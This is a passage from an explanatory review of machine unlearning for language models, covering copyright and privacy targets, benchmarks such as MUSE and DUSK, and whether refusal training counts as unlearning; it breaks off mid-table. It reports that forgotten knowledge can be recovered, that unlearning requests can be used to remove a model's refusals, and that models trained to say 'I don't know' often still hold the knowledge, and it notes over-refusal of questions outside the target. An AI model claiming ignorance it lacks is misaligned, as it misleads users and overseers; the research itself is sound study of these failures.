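| Authority | The author asks; the developer's legal team approves |
| Granularity | Entity: this novel, but not the author's other books |
| Regime | A single request |
| Boundary | The model, the library, saved answers, notes about users, and a partner company's copy of the library |
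| Policy | The chatbot may discuss passages that a user pastes in, but may not save them |
| Horizon | Six months, including the next round of fine-tuning |
| Reference for the model | A model trained on the 9,900 documents that are not about the novel |

Of the four original readings of the request, only concept removal fits this specification. Deleting only the ten documents or filtering the title would not meet it. The model may still write a murder mystery set in a lighthouse.

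The boundary also keeps the developer from quietly narrowing the task. Suppose she lists five routes by which the novel could resurface: direct questions, requests to continue a passage, library searches, saved answers and the partner's copy. She tests the first four, and all but the saved answers pass. Xu and colleagues would report both

test coverage = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

pass coverage = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%

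She can't inspect the partner's copy, but she also can't drop it from the list to improve the result. She could still easily inflate the percentages by counting direct questions in six languages as six routes. If all six passed, coverage would rise to 90% and 80% without any change to the system. Xu and colleagues therefore require studies to divide the routes the same way before anyone compares their figures.

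The specification still doesn't settle which borderline documents, such as the essays on lighthouses in fiction, are about the novel, or whether the author is entitled to have other people's reviews removed. The authority entry records who approved the request, not whether they had the right to. Xu and colleagues want developers to report such conflicts openly, though this wouldn't resolve them.

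Deciding which notes about users to delete is even harder. One note might record that a reader loves stories in which the lighthouse keeper is the culprit, which gives away the ending without naming the book. The retrained model doesn't help decide whether to delete that note. Xu and colleagues suggest replaying the chatbot's history without the event to be forgotten, but a reader who had never mentioned the novel might have talked about something else afterwards.

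## Copyrighted works and personal information

Nearly every survey mentions requests to unlearn copyrighted works and personal information. The difference between information and its wording matters for both. A note that gives away a novel's ending without quoting it, for example, contains information from the book but none of its wording. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues explain that copyright protects how someone expresses facts, not the facts themselves, whereas a model can breach a person's privacy whatever words it uses.

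Suppose a model is trained on a hospital letter saying that a Ms. Okafor came in on March 3 after a seizure, and on a magazine article about a bridge that opened in 1931. If the model's output reveals Okafor's seizure to a stranger, it exposes something she wanted to keep private, even if it copies none of the letter's wording. The model can give the year the bridge opened without infringing the magazine's copyright, because copyright doesn't protect facts.

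An evaluator who chooses the wrong test will therefore get the wrong result. A model that can't complete the letter's first sentence might seem to have forgotten the letter but still answer a question about Okafor's health. It might also seem to remember the article because it answers every question about the bridge, even though it can't reproduce a line of the text.

A test for exact wording can show that a developer has failed to remove a copyrighted work, but passing it doesn't show that the developer has complied with copyright law, at least in the United States. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues suggest that such tests may be enough for copyright, but Bogen and colleagues point out that American courts ask whether a copy is "substantially similar" in its expression, and that no simple formula covers every kind of work. A new drawing of Mickey Mouse can infringe without duplicating any existing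 one. Fiction is also harder than journalism, because a novelist has invented the characters and events that a model might describe.

### Making a model forget Harry Potter

The best-known attempt to unlearn a copyrighted work is *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), which used the chat version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. The method took about one hour of processor time, compared with 184,000 hours to pre-train the model.

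For each token in the Harry Potter books, Eldan and Russinovich tried to work out what a model not trained on the books would have predicted, which they call the *generic prediction*. They decided against simply making the books' text less probable. In the sentence "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is'", training the model away from "Harry" would mostly damage its understanding of "my name is". And if the model learned not to name Ron as Harry's best friend, it would probably name Hermione instead.

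The first step finds the tokens tied to the books. Eldan and Russinovich trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it bring up Harry Potter at the slightest hint. They then compared the scores that the two models gave to each possible next token, and penalized any token that the extra training had made more likely:

generic score = original score − α × max(0, reinforced score − original score)

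The reinforced score comes from the copy with extra training, and α is 5. Suppose the original model scores "Ron" at 10 and "her" at 8, and the reinforced model scores them at 11 and 7.5. The generic score for "Ron" is 10 − 5 × 1 = 5, while "her" stays at 8 and becomes the prediction. But the comparison is of little use when the original model is already almost certain of "Ron", because extra training then hardly changes the score.

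The second step deals with such cases by replacing the books' distinctive terms. GPT-4 read passages and listed about 1,500 of these terms with ordinary substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Jon" for "Harry". The researchers ran the original model on the rewritten passages and used those scores in the formula instead of the original ones. This alone would have taught the model to change names partway through a passage, for example by writing that Harry introduced himself as Jon. To prevent this, they left repeat appearances of a term in a passage out of training and made its substitute less likely after the first appearance.

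In the last step, they fine-tuned the original model on the books' real text, using the generic predictions as the correct answers. This trained the model to continue passages about Harry and Hermione as if it had not been trained on the books.

On 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the Harry Potter books, the model's familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell only from 57.7% to 55.7%. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model described a British actor, writer and director. When given the prompt "Ron and Hermione went", it wrote that they went to the park to play basketball.

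### Why the experiment has two readings

Triantafillou and colleagues classify this experiment as untraining, the removal of specified texts. Eldan and Russinovich's definition supports this classification, since their target is a subset of the training data and their goal is the model that retraining without that subset would have produced. They also say the method might make a model forget the Wikipedia article about the books, which they call an unwanted side effect that a developer could repair with more training.

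Liu and colleagues treat all Harry Potter content as the target, wherever the model learned it, and Blanco-Justicia and colleagues likewise classify the experiment as concept removal. The materials and tests support this reading. The forget set contained 2.1 million tokens from the books and another million tokens of computer-written discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. The prompts tested knowledge of the whole fictional world, and the researchers counted any sign of that knowledge against the method.

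The two readings also lead to different judgments of the results. After unlearning, the model still included Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich call such answers leaks, but add that they reveal nothing a person would need to read the books to know. If the target is the books, these answers are not leaks, because a model retrained on everything else would probably have learned about Hogwarts from the news. The retrained model would also have learned that Harry Potter is not a British actor, so the unlearned model's answer that he is one looks like a success for concept removal but is an error for untraining.

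A comparison with a retrained model could have shown how close the method came to either target, but Eldan and Russinovich couldn't build a reference model for either one because they had no access to Llama's training data. Their definition was based on one target and their test was suited to the other, and later authors could reasonably rely on either.

Later work found that knowledge of Harry Potter can survive unlearning. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) describes a model that had apparently forgotten him but, when asked in Russian, correctly called him a character in J.K. Rowling's novels. If the target is the concept of Harry Potter, unlearning clearly failed. But the answer is almost no evidence of whether the model retained copyrighted text, because the same sentence could appear in any newspaper.

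### Wording, knowledge and membership in MUSE

In *MUSE* (2024), Lee, Huang and colleagues test wording and information separately. They also test for any sign that the model trained on the data, which a person might want removed too. For instance, if a stranger can tell that a patient's record helped train a model for diagnosing a disease, the stranger can guess that the patient has the disease, even if the model reveals nothing from the record.

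For wording, they give the model the start of a forgotten passage and score how much its continuation overlaps with the real one. For knowledge, they ask questions that GPT-4 wrote about the text and compare the model's answers with the correct ones. For the third test they calculate

privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model

Here AUC is the probability that a random forgotten passage is harder for the model to predict than a random passage it has never seen. A strongly negative result means the model still predicts the forgotten text too easily. If the result is strongly positive, the text has become unusually hard to predict, which also reveals that the model was trained on it. For example, if the retrained model's AUC is 0.47 and the unlearned model's is 0.94, the leakage is 100%.

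One of their two collections consists of BBC news articles. In the other, the forget set is the Harry Potter books and the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about them, so a model should forget the novels but retain what fans wrote. The researchers started from models that had not been trained on the texts to be forgotten, so they could produce the retrained reference by fine-tuning, as in TOFU. The table shows some of the scores for the books as percentages.

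| Model | Wording | Knowledge of the books | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of the fan encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| Negative preference optimization, kept close to the original on the fan encyclopedia | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5 | 44.6 |
| Eldan and Russinovich's method, simplified | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 63.6 |

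The last row shows that the method removed most of the wording but almost none of the knowledge. It would serve an author worried only about copied passages nearly as well as retraining, but would be nearly useless to one who wanted the model to forget the story. These figures are not a fair test of the 2023 experiment, because Lee and colleagues used only the comparison with the reinforced model, which they applied while the model was generating text, and left out the substitute terms and the final fine-tuning.

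Gradient ascent got perfect forgetting scores by destroying the model. Lee and colleagues say that an unlearned model should behave like the retrained one, but they count any wording or knowledge score below the retrained model's as a success.

Negative preference optimization combined with ordinary training on the retain set reduced the wording score on the news articles to 1.2, far below the retrained model's 20.8. But the knowledge score was 54.6, compared with 33.1 for the retrained model, and privacy leakage was 105.8%. The method suppressed the articles' wording so strongly that an outsider could tell they had been in the training data. This might not matter to a newspaper that only wanted to stop copying, but it would matter to a patient whose records were in the training data.

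Triantafillou and colleagues say that whether an unlearning algorithm has to pass all of MUSE's tests depends on the problem. For a claim of copying, the wording test matters most. Okafor would need the knowledge test, and also the privacy test if the mere presence of her letter revealed something about her.

Methods have since improved on the privacy test. *GROM* (2026) reports a leakage of −3.80% on the news articles, where two older methods exceeded 100%. But *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the underlying measure can vary widely with the passages an evaluator samples, so a small difference from zero may mean little.

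### Facts that several documents share

The fan encyclopedia and the novels share many facts, and MUSE does not track which ones. In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a test that controls this overlap. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles, such as an interview and a career timeline. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also covers 12 who appear nowhere else. The task is to unlearn one document.

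If K_F is the knowledge in the forgotten document and K_R the knowledge in the other four, then

to be forgotten: K_F \ K_R

to be kept: K_F ∩ K_R

where ∩ means "in both". The model should also lose the forgotten document's wording, including its wording of the shared facts. This matches the retrained reference, which scored 5.2 out of 100 on questions about the 12 professors unique to the forgotten document and 98.3 on questions about the shared ones.

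None of the nine method variants came close. They scored between 24.3 and 55.1 on the facts they should have forgotten, and between 33.5 and 74.0 on the shared facts. Most of them greatly reduced verbatim copying, so an evaluator who checked only for copied text would have missed both problems.

Some of the damage was inevitable, because Jeung and colleagues ran each method until the model's score on facts found only in the retained documents fell below 70, compared with 84.8 for the retrained model. But this stopping rule doesn't explain why most methods did relatively more harm to the shared facts, which still appeared in four remaining documents. The methods seem to have targeted everything in the forgotten document.

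Jeung and colleagues also describe CoTAEval, an earlier benchmark that requires a method to remove only the wording and keep all the knowledge. A developer could choose among three published targets for the lighthouse novel. Under CoTAEval, the model should lose the chapters' text and keep the whole plot. Under DUSK, it should also lose details found only in the novel, such as the color of the keeper's coat, but keep the murderer's name because reviewers mention it. MUSE's stated aim is a model that can't answer any questions about the book, though the retrained model it uses as a reference could still name the murderer.

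DUSK's rule suits copyright well, since a newspaper can't own a fact that Wikipedia also reports, but the rule can be exactly wrong for privacy. DUSK's invented profiles include each professor's religion and email address, and under the rule, a model should keep these if another document repeats them. A real professor who wanted her religion forgotten would want it gone from every document, and repetition would make the problem worse.

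### What copyright law treats as a copy

GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over song lyrics, and the Munich Regional Court decided the case on November 11, 2025. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025), the court held that lyrics memorized in the model and lyrics in its replies both count as reproductions. The law firm Hogan Lovells adds that the court considered it irrelevant that a model stores text as probability values instead of a plain copy. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

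On this reasoning, the target is the wording inside the parameters, and a filter on the model's replies would leave one of the two infringements in place. The ruling does not cover everything a model learns from a song. CEPIC's *Groundbreaking Ruling* (2025), a statement by a trade body for picture agencies that welcomed the decision, quotes the court's definition of memorization, under which a model must "not only extract information" from the training data but adopt the data completely. The court thus distinguishes wording from information much as Blanco-Justicia and colleagues do.

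This still leaves open how a developer could show that the lyrics are gone. If a model no longer outputs them in response to a simple request but does so after a thousand clever ones, a court would have to decide whether the model still contains them. The ruling may also change. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI*, a commentary by another law firm, reported that the ruling was not yet final and that OpenAI had announced an appeal.

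American law leaves more questions open. Bogen and colleagues report that courts had rejected claims that models are "derivative works", meaning adaptations of the works they trained on. Whether a model contains a copy is a separate question. Bogen and colleagues also stress that the same output may be lawful in a parody and unlawful as a substitute for the original. A developer therefore can't list every infringing output in advance, and deleting the work from the training data would also prevent lawful uses of it.

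Matching the retrained reference also doesn't settle a copyright claim. A company might argue that its model can't have copied an artist's work because it would have produced the disputed picture even without that work. Bogen and colleagues call this argument tempting but incorrect, because other copies or adaptations of the work may remain in the data. A model can therefore meet Yoon and colleagues' strict definition of unlearning and still infringe the copyright in the work it has unlearned.

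### What the right to erasure covers

European privacy law is even less settled on this point. Researchers often assume that the right to erasure applies to trained models as well as their training data, but Bogen and colleagues say this is still under debate. The answer will affect many people. In *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, describes erasure as one of the most frequently used rights.

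Removal requests to search engines are a precedent for what an unlearning request might contain. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues describe Google's form, which asks people to list the web pages that mention them, the searches that lead to those pages, and their reasons for requesting removal. Google then considers only those results. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a list of prompts that produce the information. But a chatbot's output is partly random, so a person might never find those prompts.

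If erasure works similarly for models, "unlearn this person" usually describes the target too broadly. Okafor may want the model to lose the fact that she had a seizure but keep the fact that she runs a bakery. Her target is a particular fact in any wording, so unlearning it is close to concept removal for a very small concept.

The reason for an unlearning request can change its target. Bogen and colleagues observe that if someone objects only because she never consented to the use of her data, deleting her records from the training data (dataset-defined deletion) may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about her from other people's data. But California's privacy regulators also treat such inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone, so the target may then be a fact that no training document states.

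The law sometimes accepts suppression instead of deletion. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to hide certain results from users in EU member states, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information. If regulators applied the same approach to chatbots, a reliable filter might satisfy Okafor's request, though a filter would not be enough under the Munich court's reasoning about lyrics.

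Even when a person asks for training data to be deleted, someone must decide which data are hers. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a person who wants her photographs removed, which might or might not include family pictures and those in which she is only in the background. Suppression avoids that decision, but a filter may need a record of Okafor's seizure to block every mention of it, so the company would have to keep the information she asked it to erase.

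## Do refusal and safety training count as unlearning?

A company could respond to Okafor's request by training its chatbot to reply "I don't know" to any question about her health. Developers use much the same procedure to make a chatbot decline requests for bomb instructions. If the training counts as unlearning in Okafor's case, it seems it should also count in the bomb case, which would make a large part of chatbot safety training unlearning. The surveys disagree on whether it counts, partly because they disagree about what the methods do to a model.

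### Four methods, step by step

*Quark* (2022), which has "reinforced unlearning" in its subtitle, trains a model on its own scored replies. As Blanco-Justicia and colleagues describe it, a developer starts with a pre-trained model, some prompts and a reward function that scores each reply, for example by how free of insults it is. The model answers the prompts, and the program sorts the replies into groups by score. With 1,000 replies and five groups, the 200 most insulting replies would get label 1 and the 200 least insulting would get label 5. The model then trains to produce each reply from its prompt and label, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Next, it answers prompts with label 5 attached, the program adds these replies to the collection, and the cycle repeats. After training, the developer attaches label 5 to every prompt.

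This procedure does not refer to training documents. One of its targets was a model's habit of repeating itself. Given the start of a biography of an officer named Headlam, a model with ordinary training wrote that he was promoted to lieutenant colonel in 1951, again in 1952, and so on up to 1963. In *Quark*'s sample from its own method, the model wrote that he was promoted once, to major general. The model is also trained to produce the unwanted kind of reply, because its training includes the group with label 1. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues caution that the model may keep sensitive information in its parameters.

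*Gradient ascent* starts from a list of unwanted texts. Ordinary training changes the parameters to reduce the loss

loss = −Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, x_t. Gradient ascent uses the same formula but moves in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ + η × (gradient of the loss)

Here θ is the model's parameters and η is the step size. The loss has no upper limit, which is a problem because the method keeps increasing it. Suppose the unwanted text is the one-word name of the murderer in the lighthouse novel. If the model gives the name a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6, and at 0.0001 it is 9.2.

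Gradient ascent pushes harder as the name becomes less likely. A model computes a raw score for each possible word before converting the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent pushes the name's score down in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the name's probability. This factor rises from 0.2 at the start to 0.99 once the name has almost disappeared, whereas in ordinary training the push fades as the model gets the answer right. Someone therefore has to stop gradient ascent in time, and the formula doesn't show when the model matches the retrained reference.

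*Negative preference optimization* comes directly from safety fine-tuning. Developers often train a model on pairs of replies, making the one that people preferred more likely and the other less likely. Negative preference optimization keeps only the second half of each pair. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, give its loss as

loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log r)

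where r is the unwanted reply's current probability divided by its original probability, β is a positive setting, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Taking the gradient shows that each step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by

w = 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and the two methods agree. If β is 1, w falls to 0.18 when the reply is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. The push therefore weakens as the reply becomes rarer, which makes the model less likely to collapse and start producing nonsense.

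Training on "I don't know" answers is the simplest of the four methods. The developer collects questions about the target, replaces each answer with a refusal, and continues ordinary training. Ren and colleagues explain that this gives the model something to say, which gradient ascent does not. But it affects the old answer only indirectly. A model that used to begin its reply with "The murderer is" now begins with "I don't", but no training example has shown it a different way to complete "The murderer is". Liu and colleagues add that the model can also start refusing questions outside the target, which can annoy users.

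### Alignment from bad examples only

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, present unlearning as a form of alignment, or making a model behave as people want. Their method needs only examples of bad replies, which makes it cheaper than the usual training on human preferences. Liu and colleagues make the same argument in their survey, which all three coauthored. Yao, Xu and Liu argue that a developer with little money should stop harmful replies first, even if useless ones take their place, because one harmful reply among hundreds can destroy a user's trust.

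Their goal is a reply that differs as much as possible from the unwanted one. They say explicitly that this is not the traditional goal of matching a retrained model. The training combines three losses:

total loss = ε₁ × forget loss + ε₂ × mismatch loss + ε₃ × retain loss

The forget loss applies gradient ascent to the harmful replies. The mismatch loss trains the model to answer harmful prompts with replies to unrelated, ordinary questions. The retain loss keeps the model's predictions on ordinary prompts close to the original model's. Each ε is the weight on one of these losses.

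An early trial with gradient ascent alone showed why the other two losses were necessary. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful replies had risen to around 60, but OPT-1.3B, a small open model, still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000 batches, it answered harmful prompts with blank space or nonsense, but its answers to ordinary questions had also stopped making sense. When asked which language everyone in Europe speaks, it repeated the word "Answer".

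Yao and colleagues also found that the format of the examples mattered. If the harmful examples are questions and the ordinary ones are passages from books, a model can learn to respond to the format alone, without unlearning anything about harm. They therefore used questions for both.

Yao and colleagues tested the models on 200 harmful prompts that the unlearning had not used. A moderation program flagged 51.5% of the original Llama 2 7B's replies as harmful, compared with 1% after gradient ascent and 3% after the full method. For OPT-1.3B, the rate fell from 53% to 3% and 7%, respectively. They conclude that the models had forgotten the concept of harmful behavior, not just the individual examples.

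The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Most of the new replies were blank or meaningless, and a moderation program has nothing to flag in a blank reply, whatever the model still contains. Yao and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation in their discussion of false answers. They say a model can avoid giving false answers just by learning to tell questions that resemble the unlearned ones from normal ones. A model that sorts questions this way and gives blank or meaningless replies to the first kind is doing what a refusal-trained model does, but without a polite refusal.

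The same problem appears in the copyright experiment, which used the first Harry Potter book. Llama 2 7B reproduced too much of the text on 81% of prompts before unlearning, 0% after gradient ascent, and 1% after the full method. But after unlearning, the model mostly continued the passages by repeating a single character, whereas a model that had never trained on the book would have continued them in ordinary prose.

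Yao and colleagues report that unlearning achieved better alignment than the usual training on human preferences, in 2% of the computing time. They don't discuss Quark because it needs good examples as well as bad ones. That exclusion suggests a boundary between unlearning and other safety training that depends on what data the developer can afford, not on what the model loses. Negative preference optimization would then count as unlearning, but training on "I don't know" would not, because Liu and colleagues class those answers as positive examples. Yet a safety team could apply either method to the same 500 questions for the same reason.

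### Which methods the surveys include

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues have the broadest definition. They start from a model with "undesirable knowledge or behavior" and want a new one "where the detected issues are no longer present". They list reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training on human rankings, as a class of unlearning methods, with Quark as its only member. Earlier in the survey, they describe this kind of training as an ordinary stage in building ChatGPT. They also discuss an instruction that tells a model to explain that it doesn't engage in harmful or unethical requests, which made one model reject up to 88% of such requests.

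Liu and colleagues' table of unlearning studies includes Quark, training on "I don't know", and a guardrail, a separate language model that guards against questions about Harry Potter or TOFU's invented authors. They propose unlearning as a less resource-intensive replacement for reinforcement learning, and also say that reinforcement learning can be used to unlearn if the reward function penalizes the target, as in Quark. But they doubt that methods which change only a model's inputs produce "genuinely unlearned models". Their definition requires eliminating the target's influence, and a guardrail doesn't change that influence. So their table is better read as a record of what researchers have called unlearning than as a list of methods that meet the definition.

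Ren and colleagues deal with this by dividing the methods into two groups. *Removal-intended* methods, such as gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, aim to eliminate the model's knowledge of the forget set or the set's traces in the model. *Suppression-intended* methods control what the model says, though it may still encode the data. These include training on "I don't know", RMU (which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text), and changes to prompts or outputs. Ren and colleagues then question their first group, saying that no theory guarantees that gradient ascent removes anything from a language model and that recent evidence suggests it may only suppress knowledge.

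Their formal definition requires outputs as close as possible to those of a retrained model. In principle, a method could meet it without removing any knowledge, by imitating the retrained model's replies. Training a model to say "I don't know" usually fails to meet the definition because the replies differ from the retrained model's, not because the knowledge remains.

Xu and colleagues judge the evidence rather than the type of method. They say that neither refusal alone nor a change in the parameters establishes removal. They also mention attacks that use unlearning requests to remove a model's refusals. So refusals can be the target of unlearning as well as a means of it, as in Yu and colleagues' experiments on the order of training.

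Other definitions do not cover safety fine-tuning. *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024), a survey of many kinds of model, defines unlearning as removing the influence of specified samples, and its standard is a model retrained without them. Safety fine-tuning adds new examples and deletes none, so it would not meet this definition. A position paper by Yoon and colleagues explicitly excludes refusal training, calling it "policy-oriented alignment".

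Yoon and colleagues sort the methods they exclude into five classes. *Suppression* makes chosen outputs less likely and includes gradient ascent and negative preference optimization. *Obfuscation*, as in RMU, makes the model confused or unreliable on the target. *Editing* replaces one answer with another, as Eldan and Russinovich did with Harry Potter. *Refusal* covers training on "I don't know", and *inference-time control* covers filters, special prompts and other measures that don't change the parameters. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a system can combine several of these and that the boundary between suppression and alignment can be blurry.

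Ren et al. and Yoon et al. both say they classify methods by intent, but they classify gradient ascent differently. Ren et al. call it a removal method because it is meant to reverse the training, while Yoon et al. call it a suppression method because it directly changes the probability of certain outputs. They disagree less about the facts, since neither team thinks gradient ascent reliably produces the retrained model.

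### Four definitions applied to five methods

All of these definitions depend only on the result, so a method could meet one of them by luck. The verdicts in the table are about what each method can be expected to achieve when it works as intended. "Non-disclosure" means users don't get the unwanted content from the system.

| Method | Retrained reference | Concept removal | "Undesirable knowledge or behavior" | Non-disclosure |
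|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Unproven: it starts from the right examples but has no way to stop at the reference | Unproven: the effect may or may not spread to the rest of the concept | Yes, if the rest of the model survives: the unwanted answers become rare | Yes, if the effect covers other wordings |
| RMU | No: it scrambles activations, which retraining would not do | Unproven: it weakens the whole subject but also disrupts sensible guesses | Yes: the model does little better than chance on the subject | Mostly: its answers on the subject become unreliable |
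| Quark | No: it has a reward function but no data to delete | No: the model still practices the unwanted behavior under a low label | Yes: the behavior becomes rarer | Partly: rarer is not never |
| "I don't know" training | No: a retrained model might guess, or answer from other sources | No: it teaches a reply without removing what the model learned | Yes for behavior, doubtful for knowledge | Yes, for as long as the model keeps refusing |
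| Output filter | No: the parameters stay the same | No, for the same reason | Disputed: the wording asks for a new model, but Blanco-Justicia and colleagues include filters | Yes, for whatever the filter catches |

Stronger suppression can move a model further from the retrained reference, as with MUSE's news articles. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison on TOFU in which a form of gradient ascent suppressed the target strongly but scored poorly on privacy because its outputs had moved away from the reference. When the evaluators left privacy out of the overall score, the ranking reversed in favor of gradient ascent.

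The third definition is so broad that it includes ordinary safety fine-tuning. Suppose a new chatbot writes insults in 80 of 1,000 test replies. The developer pays people to rank its replies, trains it on the rankings, and finds insults in only 5 of the next 1,000. The training has nearly removed an undesirable behavior, so it counts as unlearning under Blanco-Justicia and colleagues' definition, even though nobody asked for any data to be deleted or needed to know where the insults came from. The definition also covers changes unrelated to safety, such as training the model to stop misspelling "accommodate".

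A broad definition of unlearning is arguably useful to a company with a complaint about its chatbot, because a survey limited to strict deletion would leave out most of the practical options. But the company then can't tell from the word "unlearning" whether the model still contains the information it was supposed to forget.

A better argument for counting some safety training as unlearning is that its effects can spread beyond the examples used. Triantafillou and colleagues mention a study in which a model that had unlearned the steps for committing theft could also lose the steps for making a bomb, which were not in the forget set. They interpret this as the model unlearning, from a few examples, the ability to respond harmfully. Concept removal requires this kind of generalization.

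Their definition requires more than that, however. The reference is a model that never trained on any example of harmful responses, and it wouldn't necessarily refuse anything. If asked about bombs, it might explain what it had learned from chemistry textbooks, or it might be confused. Models usually learn to refuse politely through further training. Safety fine-tuning that teaches this adds a behavior the reference lacks, even if it also makes the model worse at giving harmful answers.

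### When not answering is enough

For many deployers, none of this matters. Suppose an airline fine-tunes a chatbot on its internal emails and then finds that the chatbot gives customers a staff discount code. The code expires in a month, and customers can reach the chatbot only through the airline's website. A filter that blocks the code would solve the problem in an afternoon, and retraining the model would be a waste of money. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which prompting and filtering achieved results comparable to those of fine-tuning.

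Yoon and colleagues accept that non-disclosure is valuable and often sufficient when the goal is only to control outputs. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge, but that data protection law may require removal.

The airline's solution depends on keeping control of the system. If the airline gave the model to a partner company, the filter might not go with it. Suppression inside the parameters would go with the model, but researchers have repeatedly recovered content that a model seemed to have forgotten. Non-disclosure also doesn't address a complaint about what a developer gained from the data, as with the other company's mathematical reasoning traces.

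A refusal can also be the wrong answer even when it reveals nothing. Suppose a model retrained without any of the hundred documents about the lighthouse novel answers 2 of 100 questions about the novel correctly and 70 incorrectly, and says it doesn't know the other 28. A model trained to say "I don't know" declines all 100. Their accuracy differs by only two percentage points, but they give different kinds of reply to 72 questions.

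### What a model should say after forgetting

The definitions also imply different ways a model should respond when asked about something it has forgotten. For Yoon and colleagues, it should say whatever the retrained model would say, even if that is a confident mistake. Yao and colleagues accept nonsense or blank space and think that no answer is better than a false one, so they criticize Eldan and Russinovich's model for describing Harry Potter as an actor.

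*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to lose the target knowledge and admit that it doesn't know. This standard, *honest unlearning*, also requires the model to answer consistently when asked again and to stay useful and honest about what it retains. The paper illustrates the risk of dishonest unlearning with Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from sale because it endangered the heart. After RMU, a model made up a description of the drug, and after negative preference optimization it produced repetitive nonsense.

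They tested nine methods on questions from the biology part of WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, using Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. The methods came from three families: refusal training, gradient ascent and its relatives, and methods that randomize activations. For each question the model refused, they asked a mild follow-up question and calculated

two-round refusal rate = first refusal rate × share of those refusals that survived the follow-up

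The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Refused the first time | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

RMU made the model worse at biology but no more likely to answer "I don't know." Adding "I don't know" training produced many refusals, but the model still refused after the follow-up question in fewer than half of those cases.

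"I don't know" training without RMU had a worse fault. The model often said it didn't know but still scored high on multiple-choice questions about the same subject, so many of its claims not to know were false. The usual safety refusal, "I can't help with that", describes what the chatbot will do, not what it knows, so it can be true whether or not the model still has the knowledge. That wording would be better for a developer who only suppresses an answer.

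Gu and colleagues also added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions. Models treated with gradient ascent or related methods chose it very often, but they did so at a similar rate when the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California". They seemed to be choosing the option for its position at the end of the list. When the researchers shuffled the options, the model treated with negative preference optimization chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the sentence about the weather 17.7% of the time, both close to the 20% expected by chance.

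ReVa, Gu and colleagues' own method, starts with a model already trained with a method such as RMU. It extracts the activation pattern associated with refusal from 20 prompts that the model refuses. It then trains the model to move its activations toward this pattern on forget-set text, whereas RMU used a random direction. This took about 6 minutes, compared with 211 minutes for "I don't know" training on the same hardware. The result is still limited, since the model trained with RMU and then ReVa chose "I don't know" on only 7.2% of the multiple-choice questions, and Gu and colleagues tested forgetting only on the WMDP benchmark.

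Their definition of dishonesty is also too broad because it includes a model that confidently gives the answer it was supposed to forget. If the model still has the knowledge, a correct answer is a failure to forget rather than a lie.

Honest unlearning can conflict with matching the retrained model. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B refused only 1.9% of the questions, although it gets more than a third of the biology questions wrong. A version retrained without the hazardous biology would probably guess just as freely, so ReVa's refusals make the model less like the retrained one. The conflict would largely disappear if developers trained their models from the start to answer "I don't know" about anything they had not learned, because the retrained model and a correctly unlearned model would then both give that answer.

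This would suit Okafor better than a refusal trained specially for her. If a chatbot discusses other people freely but always declines to talk about her health, a stranger can guess that there is something to hide. She needs the chatbot to respond to questions about her as it would to questions about people who weren't in its training data. But an open refusal to give bomb instructions reveals nothing important, and it is less dangerous than an invented recipe that someone might try.

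## Do the surveys conflate their targets?

Refusing to answer can keep bomb instructions from users, but refusing to answer a question about Okafor's medical history can draw attention to it. A method that works for one kind of request may therefore fail for another, and a survey that covers both has to make clear which target each result applies to.

A survey can cover copyrighted books, dangerous capabilities and toxic replies without conflating them, as long as it gives each target its own standard. It does conflate targets if it formally defines unlearning for one and then reviews work on others as if the definition applied, which is a *mismatch*. It also conflates them if it uses a result about one target to support a claim about another, which is *borrowed evidence*.

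The table compares nine surveys, including *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, a March 2026 preprint that sorts methods by the practical problems they address, such as heavy computation or damage to the model. None of the surveys describes itself in terms of mismatch or borrowing, so the last column is an interpretation, and some of the judgments in it are debatable.

| Survey | Definition of unlearning | Formal reference | Targets listed | Fit with the work covered |
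|---|---|---|---|---|
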